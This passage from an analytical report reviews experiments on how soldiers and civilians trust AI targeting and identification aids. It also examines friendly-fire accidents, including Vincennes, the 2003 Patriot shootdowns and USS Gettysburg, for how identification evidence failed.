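The contrast with the aircraft experiments is partly due to different ways of counting reversals. Holbrook and colleagues reported reversals as a share of disagreements, while the 23 per cent for civilians in the West Point comparison is a share of all rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts the first answer in about half of those rounds, regardless of the person's skill. The civilians could therefore have reversed their answers in up to 46 per cent of disagreements, and the cadets in up to 28 per cent. Both rates are still lower than in the drone simulation,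 but the gap is much smaller than the one between the reported figures.

### Labels that cadets ignored

Australian researchers got nearly the opposite result. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner who used a remote weapon, 500 metres from a checkpoint, to protect colleagues on foot. In clips of about 20 seconds, a person appeared and took out a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. The trainees were ordered to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. To imitate software that labels objects in video, the screen showed a correct label, an incorrect label or no label.

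Labels had no statistically significant effect on how often participants made the right decision. With clear footage, the 54 participants were right 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 people. The share of right decisions fell to 69.4 per cent overall, but the labels still had no significant effect. Participants with blurred footage were more likely to report that a label had influenced them, for better or worse.

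The participants could have used the help, as many of them shot a person holding an unusually shaped camera. The researchers' statistical model estimates that, with clear footage and an incorrect label, participants had a 94 per cent chance of making the right decision about a person in uniform with a rifle, but a 32 per cent chance if the same person had the camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the participants as hesitant to shoot. They report figures of 96.1 per cent for withholding fire and 68.9 per cent for shooting, and interpret these as success rates in clips where each was the correct choice. The figures fit the rest of their results only if they mean that 96.1 per cent of decisions to withhold fire were right and 68.9 per cent of decisions to shoot were right. If so, the participants' main fault was shooting too readily.

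With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a separate article about what appear to be the same experiments, the Australian Army Research Centre says it would be "too hasty" to conclude that such labels will have no effect in battle. Also, half the labels were wrong, and many participants said they stopped trusting them after noticing the first mistake. Ignoring labels that are no better than chance is good judgement, so the result does not show how the same people would treat a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time.

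### Israeli personnel and human intelligence officers

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

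The underlying paper is almost certainly *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, it reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of a real targeting system. It has the most realistic software of these studies and by far the largest military sample.

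However, willingness to approve a strike does not show whether the decision was correct. A preference for human intelligence officers is algorithm aversion only if the AI's information is at least as good as theirs. People could also prefer officers and still show automation bias. If they approved 60 per cent of unjustified strikes recommended by software and 70 per cent of those recommended by officers, they would trust the software less than the officers but still too much. The comparison weakens the claim that soldiers defer to machines more than to people, but it does not establish that they catch a machine's mistakes.

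### Why the results differ

The experiments asked for different kinds of judgement, and they gave people different chances to check the advice.

| Experiment | Could people check the advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | Yes, against a guide to the aircraft's features | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians |
| Holbrook and colleagues | No, only against a brief memory | People reversed most choices when the robot disagreed |
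| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Usually, by looking at the object | Labels had no significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | In part, when they received more detail | People preferred human advice until they had more detail |

How often people deferred to the machine seems to depend most on whether they could check its answer. They deferred most often when they had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion. Horowitz and Kahn found a smaller effect in the same direction, with harder aircraft pictures raising the rate of changed answers after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. A warship operator's situation may be closer to that of people in the drone simulation than to the Australian gunner's, because a distant contact is only a symbol on a display. The operator can check it through other sensors and units, but that takes longer than looking at a picture.

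Time pressure probably matters too, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. The harder aircraft pictures came with less time and more hidden features, so either could have made people change their answers. Several Australian participants felt no urgency. None of the experiments reproduced a long watch, with hours of boredom followed by 30 contacts at once.

The two groups responded differently to high stakes. The Israeli participants became more wary of AI as the expected collateral damage rose, while the volunteers in the drone simulation deferred to a robot even after seeing pictures of dead civilians. One possible reason is that people are willing to rely on a machine for a test of memory, like the drone task, but not for the moral judgement about acceptable harm that approving a strike involves.

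Military or professional experience does not reliably prevent people from trusting automation too much. In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani put pilots through a simulated engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not burning, 75 per cent of the pilots did so, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist. The pilots' own instruments showed evidence that contradicted the advice. The cadets may have done better because they had just practised the task and could see all the evidence in one picture.

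The quality of the aid may be the biggest difference between these experiments and real operations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew whose software has been right for months has much less reason to stay alert than a participant whose aid is wrong half the time, so a 12-minute laboratory test could underestimate how readily that crew would accept the software's first serious mistake.

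### The dispute over Lavender

The most widely cited example of over-trust in war is Israel's Lavender system, which marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham (2024) interviewed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to everyone marked, about 3,700 people would have been marked in error.

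The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that its software is a tool for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and military orders. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues also say that the reports of targets being reviewed within seconds are likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. *Black Box Warfare*, however, repeats the 20-second figure, according to a reader who quotes the paper in a comment on Schneier's post.

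The two accounts disagree about how carefully officers checked, and records of the time spent on each target could help settle the question. The public evidence consists largely of anonymous testimony for one account and statements by an army defending its conduct for the other. Some officers may have checked quickly while others followed the stated procedure.

Even if every report of hasty review is accurate, the cause may be command policy rather than automation bias. Suppose a commander decides to accept targets that the system scores at 80 per cent and orders officers to confirm only the person's sex. If an officer obeys, any resulting error comes from the commander's threshold and procedure, not from the officer's trust in the system, and teaching the officer to be more sceptical would not remove it. For the same reason, the aversion that Israeli personnel showed in an experiment does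 not disprove the reports from Gaza. Study participants have no quota of targets and no superior waiting for the next approval.

### Stating how reliable an aid is

Several remedies for misplaced trust have some experimental support, and the simplest is to tell people how often the aid is right. The clearest military tests involve identification aids for rifles, which work like IFF. When a soldier points the rifle at someone, the aid sends a query and shows "friend" if it gets a valid reply and "unknown" if it does not.

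An "unknown" signal is stronger evidence of an enemy when friendly transponders work more reliably. Suppose a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, with no civilians nearby. If 90 per cent of the friends' transponders answer, the aid shows "unknown" for 5 friends and 50 enemies, so 91 per cent of the unknowns are hostile. If only half answer, it shows "unknown" for 25 friends and 50 enemies, so only 67 per cent are hostile. The soldier sees the same signal in both cases but should be much slower to shoot in the second.

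Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether people adjust their reliance on an identification aid to match its reliability. Twenty-four participants did a simulated shooting task with and without an aid whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was and measured response bias, a person's general readiness to shoot, as distinct from the ability to tell friend from enemy. Those who knew the reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience.

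In a follow-up, *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson put the aid's reliability on the display. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when the two were shown separately. This supports placing a warning about a weak label on the label itself, so that operators see both together.

Both experiments used figures that the researchers knew to be correct. The mix of friends, enemies and civilians may differ in the field, so the hostile share of unknowns measured in training could be badly wrong in a village. A wrong figure can do more harm when operators follow it closely. In the West Point experiment, a false statement misled careful people. The cadets trusted the "extensively tested" adviser more, as good training would teach them to, but the experimenters had made it no more accurate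 than the other one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Talbert would hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and designers could also hide the whole recommendation until then. Participants in the aircraft experiments and the drone simulation all answered before receiving advice, so these experiments can't show whether that order helped. But the volunteers in the drone simulation still reversed most of the choices that the robot disputed, so making a judgement first is not enough when people have little confidence in it.

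*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least. On a warship, crews who dislike such a design could enter a token first answer to see the advice sooner.

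### Showing reasons

The Israeli experiments suggest that giving operators reasons for a recommendation can correct too little trust. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the second experiment gave participants three pieces of source data for each proposed strike, and their preference for human analysts then shrank. *Black Box Warfare* reports in its abstract that explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

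Explanations may also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. A classifier that mistakes a crane for a rocket launcher can highlight the long boom and the stabilising legs, and an operator may find this convincing because both features are really there. To find out whether explanations help, researchers would have to show them with both right and wrong advice and count how often people accept each. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the advice independently, and that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. For the operator of an identification system, "no valid IFF reply, last query 40 seconds ago" is more useful than a fluent paragraph because the operator can check it with another query.

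### Training with aids that fail

Experiencing a failure seems to change behaviour more than being warned that failures are possible. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with the help of software. Those who saw some wrong diagnoses in training checked the software's later advice more thoroughly. The sample was too small to show convincingly that they also made fewer wrong decisions.

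The Australian experiment shows how this training could go too far, since participants who saw one wrong label stopped trusting later correct ones. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use an aid that is right about 80 per cent of the time. Trainers could similarly match the aid's error rate to that of the real system. They should also reproduce the system's typical faults, such as a classifier failing at steep camera angles or an interrogator missing replies on one bearing, because these can teach a crew which labels to check. Random errors can teach it only to trust the system less overall.

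Trainers would then need to score trainees on both how many wrong labels they correct and how many right labels they overturn. Trainers should also include some hostile contacts that the software does not flag, because a trainee who only reviews alerts gets no practice at noticing what the software misses.

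## Accidents in which a contact was given the wrong identity

The experiments on trust could not reproduce a crew under fire, hours into a watch, using equipment that had usually worked. Investigations of real accidents can describe such crews, but they are biased because investigators study the engagements that went wrong and already know what the contact was. Their reports are therefore good evidence of how a contact comes to be given the wrong identity, but not of how often this happens.

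### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the Airbus and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were shooting at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the formal US investigation, had the sensor data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civil air route and transmitting an ordinary civil transponder code.

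The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 largely because of one IFF reading. The airliner was replying with code 6760 in Mode 3, which civil and military aircraft share. The sailor responsible for identification instead saw code 1100 in Mode 2, a military mode, and the crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

Fogarty thought the sailor's console was most likely reading a different aircraft. The console accepted replies only from within a limited span of distances, called a range gate. The sailor had selected the contact just after take-off and left the gate in place while the airliner flew out of it. Bandar Abbas was both a civil and a military airfield, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Moving the gate to the contact's current position and querying it again would have exposed the error within seconds.

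Crew members then reported that the contact was descending toward the ship. The tapes show that it never descended and was passing 12,000 feet (3,700 metres) at about 380 knots shortly before the ship fired. Fogarty's report attributes the false altitude reports largely to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit the data to the attack they expect.

A more mechanical explanation is that the airliner's track number changed. Vincennes had first tracked it as 4474, while the frigate USS Sides tracked it as 4131. When the software recognised that these were the same aircraft, it kept 4131 and released 4474, which was then reassigned to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone on Vincennes who then asked about 4474 could have received accurate readings for the US aircraft instead of the airliner. Kristen Dotterway examined the number changes in a 1992 thesis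 at the Naval Postgraduate School.

The two explanations are compatible, because a crew that already expected an attack would have easily accepted a figure that showed a descent. The track-number explanation is harder to confirm than the IFF one because it depends on which number each person had in mind during a few noisy minutes, which the tapes could not record.

The ship's displays made the mistake harder to notice because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. To tell whether the contact was climbing, an operator had to call up its altitude on a small readout and compare it with the previous figure from memory. The airliner was gaining roughly 900 feet (270 metres) every half minute, so two readings 30 seconds apart would have ruled out a dive. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

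According to the investigation, Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's position, speed and climb and correctly recorded its civil code. It did not identify the contact as an airliner, because it was not designed to recognise aircraft types. The contact carried the cautious label "unknown, assumed enemy" because it had taken off from an Iranian airfield. The crew supplied the wrong identity themselves. They did not overrule a correct identification from Aegis, although popular accounts often claim they did.

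Sharing data gave the force a second chance to identify the track correctly. The captain of the Sides was watching the same track and judged that it was not a threat, but his judgement did not reach the captain of the Vincennes in a form that changed the decision. Link 11, the older data link between the ships, carried the track's position and number but not the Sides captain's reasons for dismissing it.

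Two further checks failed. The crew consulted a list of airline flights but did not match the contact to Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. They also broadcast repeated warnings, but sent most of them on a military distress frequency that airliners do not monitor. On the civil frequency, they addressed an unidentified aircraft without quoting its transponder code, so the airline pilots may not have realised that the warnings were meant for them. According to Fogarty, the captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That was enough time to repeat the IFF query or read the altitude twice, though he was also directing a gun battle.

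### Two aircraft and the Patriot system, 2003

In the Patriot accidents of 2003, software assigned the wrong identity. On the night of 22–23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying directly toward them.

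A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the Patriot system had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. Patriot identified these missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado happened to meet these criteria as it descended toward its base.

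The Tornado gave no IFF reply when the battery queried it. The board thought that its transponder had probably lost power, and that the aircrew had received no warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, one of the two modes the battery could have used to recognise the aircraft. If the transponder had no power, the missing codes made no difference that night, but they would still have left the battery with only one way of recognising other friendly aircraft.

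Shared data could have compensated for a transponder that wasn't working, but the battery had very little of it. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so it could not see the wider air picture, in which other units might have been tracking the Tornado as a friend. The board described the battery as operating autonomously, meaning without direct control from a higher headquarters, and its crew decided to fire despite these limits.

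The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. The board believed that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for Patriot to reclassify it. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew, so the board's argument is convincing only because Iraq was so unlikely to launch one. Checking by voice with a unit that had the full air picture would have been safer, if the improvised radio route could have carried the call in time.

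On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported an Iraqi ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). Interference between Patriot radars operating close together may have produced the false track. Batteries had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution since the loss of the Tornado. When the missile symbol appeared, an officer at the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

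The officer meant to prepare for an engagement, but in that mode the order amounted to permission to engage. The standby rule required a person to act before any launch, but it failed as a safeguard because the person who acted was not deciding whether to shoot. Comparing the track with data from a radar outside the affected group might have exposed the error, since interference between two radars would not create the same false missile track on a third.

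In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's IFF had performed poorly, that batteries had too little information from other units, and that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

The task was also hard because friendly flights far outnumbered missile attacks. By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during a period in which Iraq made nine ballistic-missile attacks, or more than 4,000 sorties per attack. Even if Patriot had detected all nine attacks and mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about 13 missiles, four of which would have been friendly aircraft. A battery that fired automatically at every reported missile would then have been wrong almost a third of the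 time.

### Two missiles from USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had much better networks than Vincennes or the Patriot batteries, but it still fired at two friendly jets. In December 2024 it was responsible for air defence for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, which was fighting the Houthis in the Red Sea. On the night of the accident, the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). The cruiser then launched an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other aircraft and was returning to the carrier.

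TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what the aircrews experienced. The pilot of the downed jet first assumed the missile was meant for a Houthi drone or cruise missile. When it turned toward the jet, both crew members ejected, and rescuers later recovered them. The crew of a second Super Hornet, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile turning toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as 100 feet (30 metres), which is consistent, since a Super Hornet is about 60 feet long. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

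The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025, and Air Force Times used it to put together a timeline. The times of the shots are in Coordinated Universal Time, which the military calls Zulu, and the earlier times appear to be as well. Local time in Yemen is three hours ahead.

| Zulu, 21 December | Yemen time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 17:00 | About 20:00 | The planned strikes on Yemen launch |
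| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | About 21:00 to just after midnight | Link 16 is down |
| 23:25 | 02:25, 22 December | Reports of the engagement begin, and a member of the carrier group's staff sees friendly symbols on the supposed missile |
| By 23:26 | By 02:26 | Gettysburg has fired both missiles |
| Almost 23:30 | Almost 02:30 | The battle watch captain has still not ordered a halt |

The Navy dates the accident to 22 December, while the timeline puts it on the 21st because it uses Zulu time. TWZ places the first ejection "shortly before 2 a.m. local time", which does not match the converted local time of 02:25. A ship's clock set two hours ahead of Zulu would have read 01:25, which does not match either. The minute-by-minute Zulu times are the better guide.

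### What was missing from the cruiser's picture

Gettysburg had at least three ways to recognise a returning jet without seeing it. The ship could query the jet's transponder, receive the jet's own position report over Link 16, or use the tracks of an E-2D radar aircraft overhead, but each of these methods had developed faults.

Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, said the IFF system had been failing intermittently, according to TWZ's account of the investigation. The display sometimes showed stale replies and sometimes showed no Mode 5 replies, so operators did not see the strongest evidence that an aircraft was friendly. At other times the IFF data did not correlate with CEC's shared tracks, so a jet could answer correctly without its reply being attached to its track on the screen. A friendly aircraft that was answering could therefore look silent, as in the invented case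 of the silent aircraft, where the interrogator was broken. Watchstanders also described "spiral tracks", presumably false paths that curled across the display.

Link 16 was unreliable too. The investigation found that its performance had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, with numerous losses of the link in the days and hours before the shots. The three-hour outage that evening ended more than two hours before the shots, so it cannot by itself explain the accident. The investigators also listed a fault involving the PPLI position reports. A data link can carry other tracks while these reports fail to arrive or display properly, and an operator who sees the link working may assume that the friendly picture is complete.

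The radar picture also had gaps at the time. The E-2D's radar was malfunctioning, and Gettysburg had reduced its own SPY-1 radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, restoring it only shortly before firing. Without a track going back to Yemen to reassure the crew, an aircraft that appeared close to the ship when full coverage returned could look like a missile that had just come over the horizon. The public accounts do not establish that this happened to the two Super Hornets, but it would help to explain why the crew mistook aircraft of that size for cruise missiles.

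The jets appeared as "unknown", which was wrong only because the evidence to label them "friend" existed but had not been used. The published findings do not indicate that software proposed "hostile". The crew themselves decided that the "unknown" contacts were cruise missiles.

### What the cruiser's crew believed

A new watch took over in the combat information centre while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The fault had also not been reported properly up the chain of command, so their superiors were unlikely to warn them. According to Air Force Times, investigators said the result was an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

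They also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, which may have done more harm than any single equipment fault. In Bayesian terms, the crew had set the prior for "friend" close to zero. On that assumption, any contact in the air was an enemy or a stranger, and only a definite friendly reply was likely to change their minds. They could not count on getting one because the IFF system was faulty.

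The false count began with the planning of the strikes, in which Gettysburg took no part. The Aviationist quotes the investigation's finding that members of the watch team did not understand the timing, the departure and return routes, or the likely Houthi response. The air wing's air-defence briefing had not reached all the units involved, and the air-defence commander had not fully approved it. The Houthis then retaliated sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the group against drones and missiles. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he had called his superiors to object. As a result, more jets were in the air than the cruiser's crew had prepared for, and they were on different tasks and returning at different times.

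Two quick checks could have exposed the error. The crew could have asked the Truman by voice how many aircraft it was still waiting to recover. The answer would have corrected the belief that all of them were aboard, without relying on IFF or Link 16. An operator could also have tested the IFF equipment on a known friend, such as the ship's own helicopter before it landed. The supposed missiles were on an approach to the carrier, as returning jets would be.

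The correct identity was already visible elsewhere in the strike group. According to Air Force Times, at 23:25 the group's legal adviser noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what others had labelled an anti-ship missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising the group's operations, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear some calls to stop, and that there was confusion about what the ship was shooting at. The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but by the time commanders recognised the danger it was too late to use it.

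### The Navy's findings on command and training

The investigation held Hodges most responsible. It concluded that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. It also accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. He had lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it.

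Responsibility extended beyond the captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. They did not provide what the Navy calls forceful backup, in which a subordinate or colleague who sees a mistake challenges it until somebody responds. The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

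That finding needs careful reading, because information held somewhere in the strike group was not necessarily on the captain's display. The legal adviser's screen showed friendly tracks, and the Truman's crew knew they were still recovering aircraft. Gettysburg's crew had some of the evidence too, since The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have indicated friendly aircraft. But people who were not making the decision had the most convincing evidence. The captain's main failure was not seeking the information that the rest of the group failed to pass on.

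The ships had had little practice working together. The Navy had planned a ten-day group exercise before the deployment but cut it to two days because it lacked a tanker to refuel the ships. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the strikes. An officer from the group told investigators that the short exercise had left no time to find out what did not work and try something else. A crew that had spent more time with the air wing would have been more likely to know its return procedures and to notice when the display did not match them.

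Published summaries disagree about the role of equipment failures. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official announcement, blames too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and a lack of cohesion across the group, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists malfunctions in the IFF system and the E-2D's radar. The investigation's conclusion about the captain's decision, as quoted by TWZ, cites the "deficient condition" of the ship's systems, including IFF and the Link 16 position reports. Although these faults did not force anyone to fire, they removed the evidence that would most easily have prevented the shots.

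Breaking Defense reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The crew assumed that the display would have shown a friendly contact as friendly. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, since they were not following a firm recommendation from the software.

Little information about discipline is public. The Navy replaced Hodges in January 2025. Air Force Times reported that he was relieved, while The Washington Times reported that he left after a standard two-year tour. The Navy also uses "relieved" for a routine handover, so both reports can be true, and his departure does not establish that he was punished. Officials say they took action against those involved but will not describe it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote in his endorsement that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's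 equipment problems and limited proficiency.

### Repairs after the Gettysburg accident

In December 2025, a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had found the same IFF interoperability problem "across the board" in its surface warships. By then the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system, and the officer said the work was still under way. That figure covers Aegis software problems in general, not only those involving IFF.

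The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships. It has not published results showing whether crews now detect IFF faults sooner or report them to the next watch. In April 2026, Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the Navy's programme office for combat systems, said that the Navy could now observe how systems performed in combat and send improvements to ships at sea much faster. His main example was defence against drones, according to Taylor (2026), in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*. Faster updates should help the Navy deal with the next IFF fault, but his account does not show that it has fixed this one.

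A software repair solves only part of the problem. If IFF replies now attach reliably to the right tracks, a returning jet should appear as a friend. But equipment will still fail in other ways, and the outcome will then depend on whether the watch knows about the failure. A running count of replies from known friends would have shown the new watch the fault even if the old watch forgot to mention it.

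### Tower 22, a German frigate and Kuwait

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. According to early reports citing US officials, the drone arrived at about the same time as a returning American drone, and the defenders may have held their fire because they mistook it for a friendly one. If so, the error was the opposite of those made by the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, which fired on aircraft they had wrongly identified as hostile.

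Later reporting weakened that account. Within days, The Washington Post described a preliminary military assessment that the drone had probably flown too low for the outpost's defences to detect it. If so, the defenders had no contact on their screens to misidentify. They would have needed better sensor coverage, rather than the strict return routes or transponders for friendly drones that help prevent a mix-up. The early report is a plausible warning about mixing friendly and hostile drones, but it is weak evidence that such a mistake led to the soldiers' deaths.

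A month later, in the Red Sea, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone. The Maritime Executive reports that the crew could not identify the drone and concluded that it was a threat. Both missiles missed because of an unspecified "technical error". A German defence ministry spokesman said it became clear only in hindsight that the drone was not hostile. The frigate's crew apparently knew that they lacked an identification, unlike the crew of Gettysburg, who believed they had one. They needed the drone's operator to tell the other forces in the area that it was there.

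In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwait shot down three US F-15E fighters. If each fighter had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing to answer an IFF query, all three would fail about once in 8,000 times. A common cause is much more likely, such as mismatched codes, a faulty interrogator, a missing link between the allied forces, or a shooter who never sent a query. The losses show only that the shooter either did not receive a friendly identification or fired despite it. Identifying the cause would require the records of the queries and of the tracks that the two forces shared.

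### Three ways the evidence failed

The cases differ in whether the crew trusted wrong output, disregarded correct data, or failed to notice that data was missing. Several involved more than one of these errors.

| Case | Wrong output that people trusted | Correct data that people disregarded | Missing data that nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A military IFF code from another aircraft | The climb and the civil code | None decisive |
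| Tornado, 2003 | The label "anti-radiation missile" | None established | The Tornado's failed transponder |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic-missile track that did not exist | None established | None established |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | A display on which friends appeared as "unknown" | Signs on the ship and friendly tracks elsewhere in the group | IFF replies and friendly position reports |
| Tower 22, 2024 | None, if the later assessment is right | None established | The drone itself |

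Placing the Hessen and Kuwaiti cases in the table would require guessing. The Hessen's crew knew that they had no identification for the contact, and how to classify the Kuwaiti case depends on what the shooter's equipment showed.

Only the two Patriot accidents fit the common picture of people deferring to a machine that presents a wrong answer as certain, but the crews had different roles. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a label and fired, whereas the officer in the F/A-18 case may not have realised that his order would cause a launch. Telling operators to be more sceptical could have helped the Tornado's attackers, but it would have done little in the F/A-18 case unless somebody had also changed the firing mode or explained what "ready" meant in it.

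On both Vincennes and Gettysburg, people treated one IFF result as a fact about the contact without testing how the equipment had produced it. The Vincennes crew relied on a reply that came from the wrong place, while the lack of a reply on Gettysburg was caused by the ship's own equipment. Trusting the machine more would have been dangerous aboard Gettysburg, where the display was the source of the trouble, although Vincennes, the clearest case of disregarded data, is often cited as a reason to do so.

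Missing data is the hardest failure for a crew to catch, because the display looks the same whether a friend is absent or present but not shown. More sharing does not always help. Gettysburg's crew had Link 16, CEC and a radar aircraft, so they had good reason to expect friends to appear on the display and were more likely to trust an empty space. The Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border knew that their communications equipment had not arrived, whereas the watch on Gettysburg had nearly every link a warship can have but did not know which ones were working.
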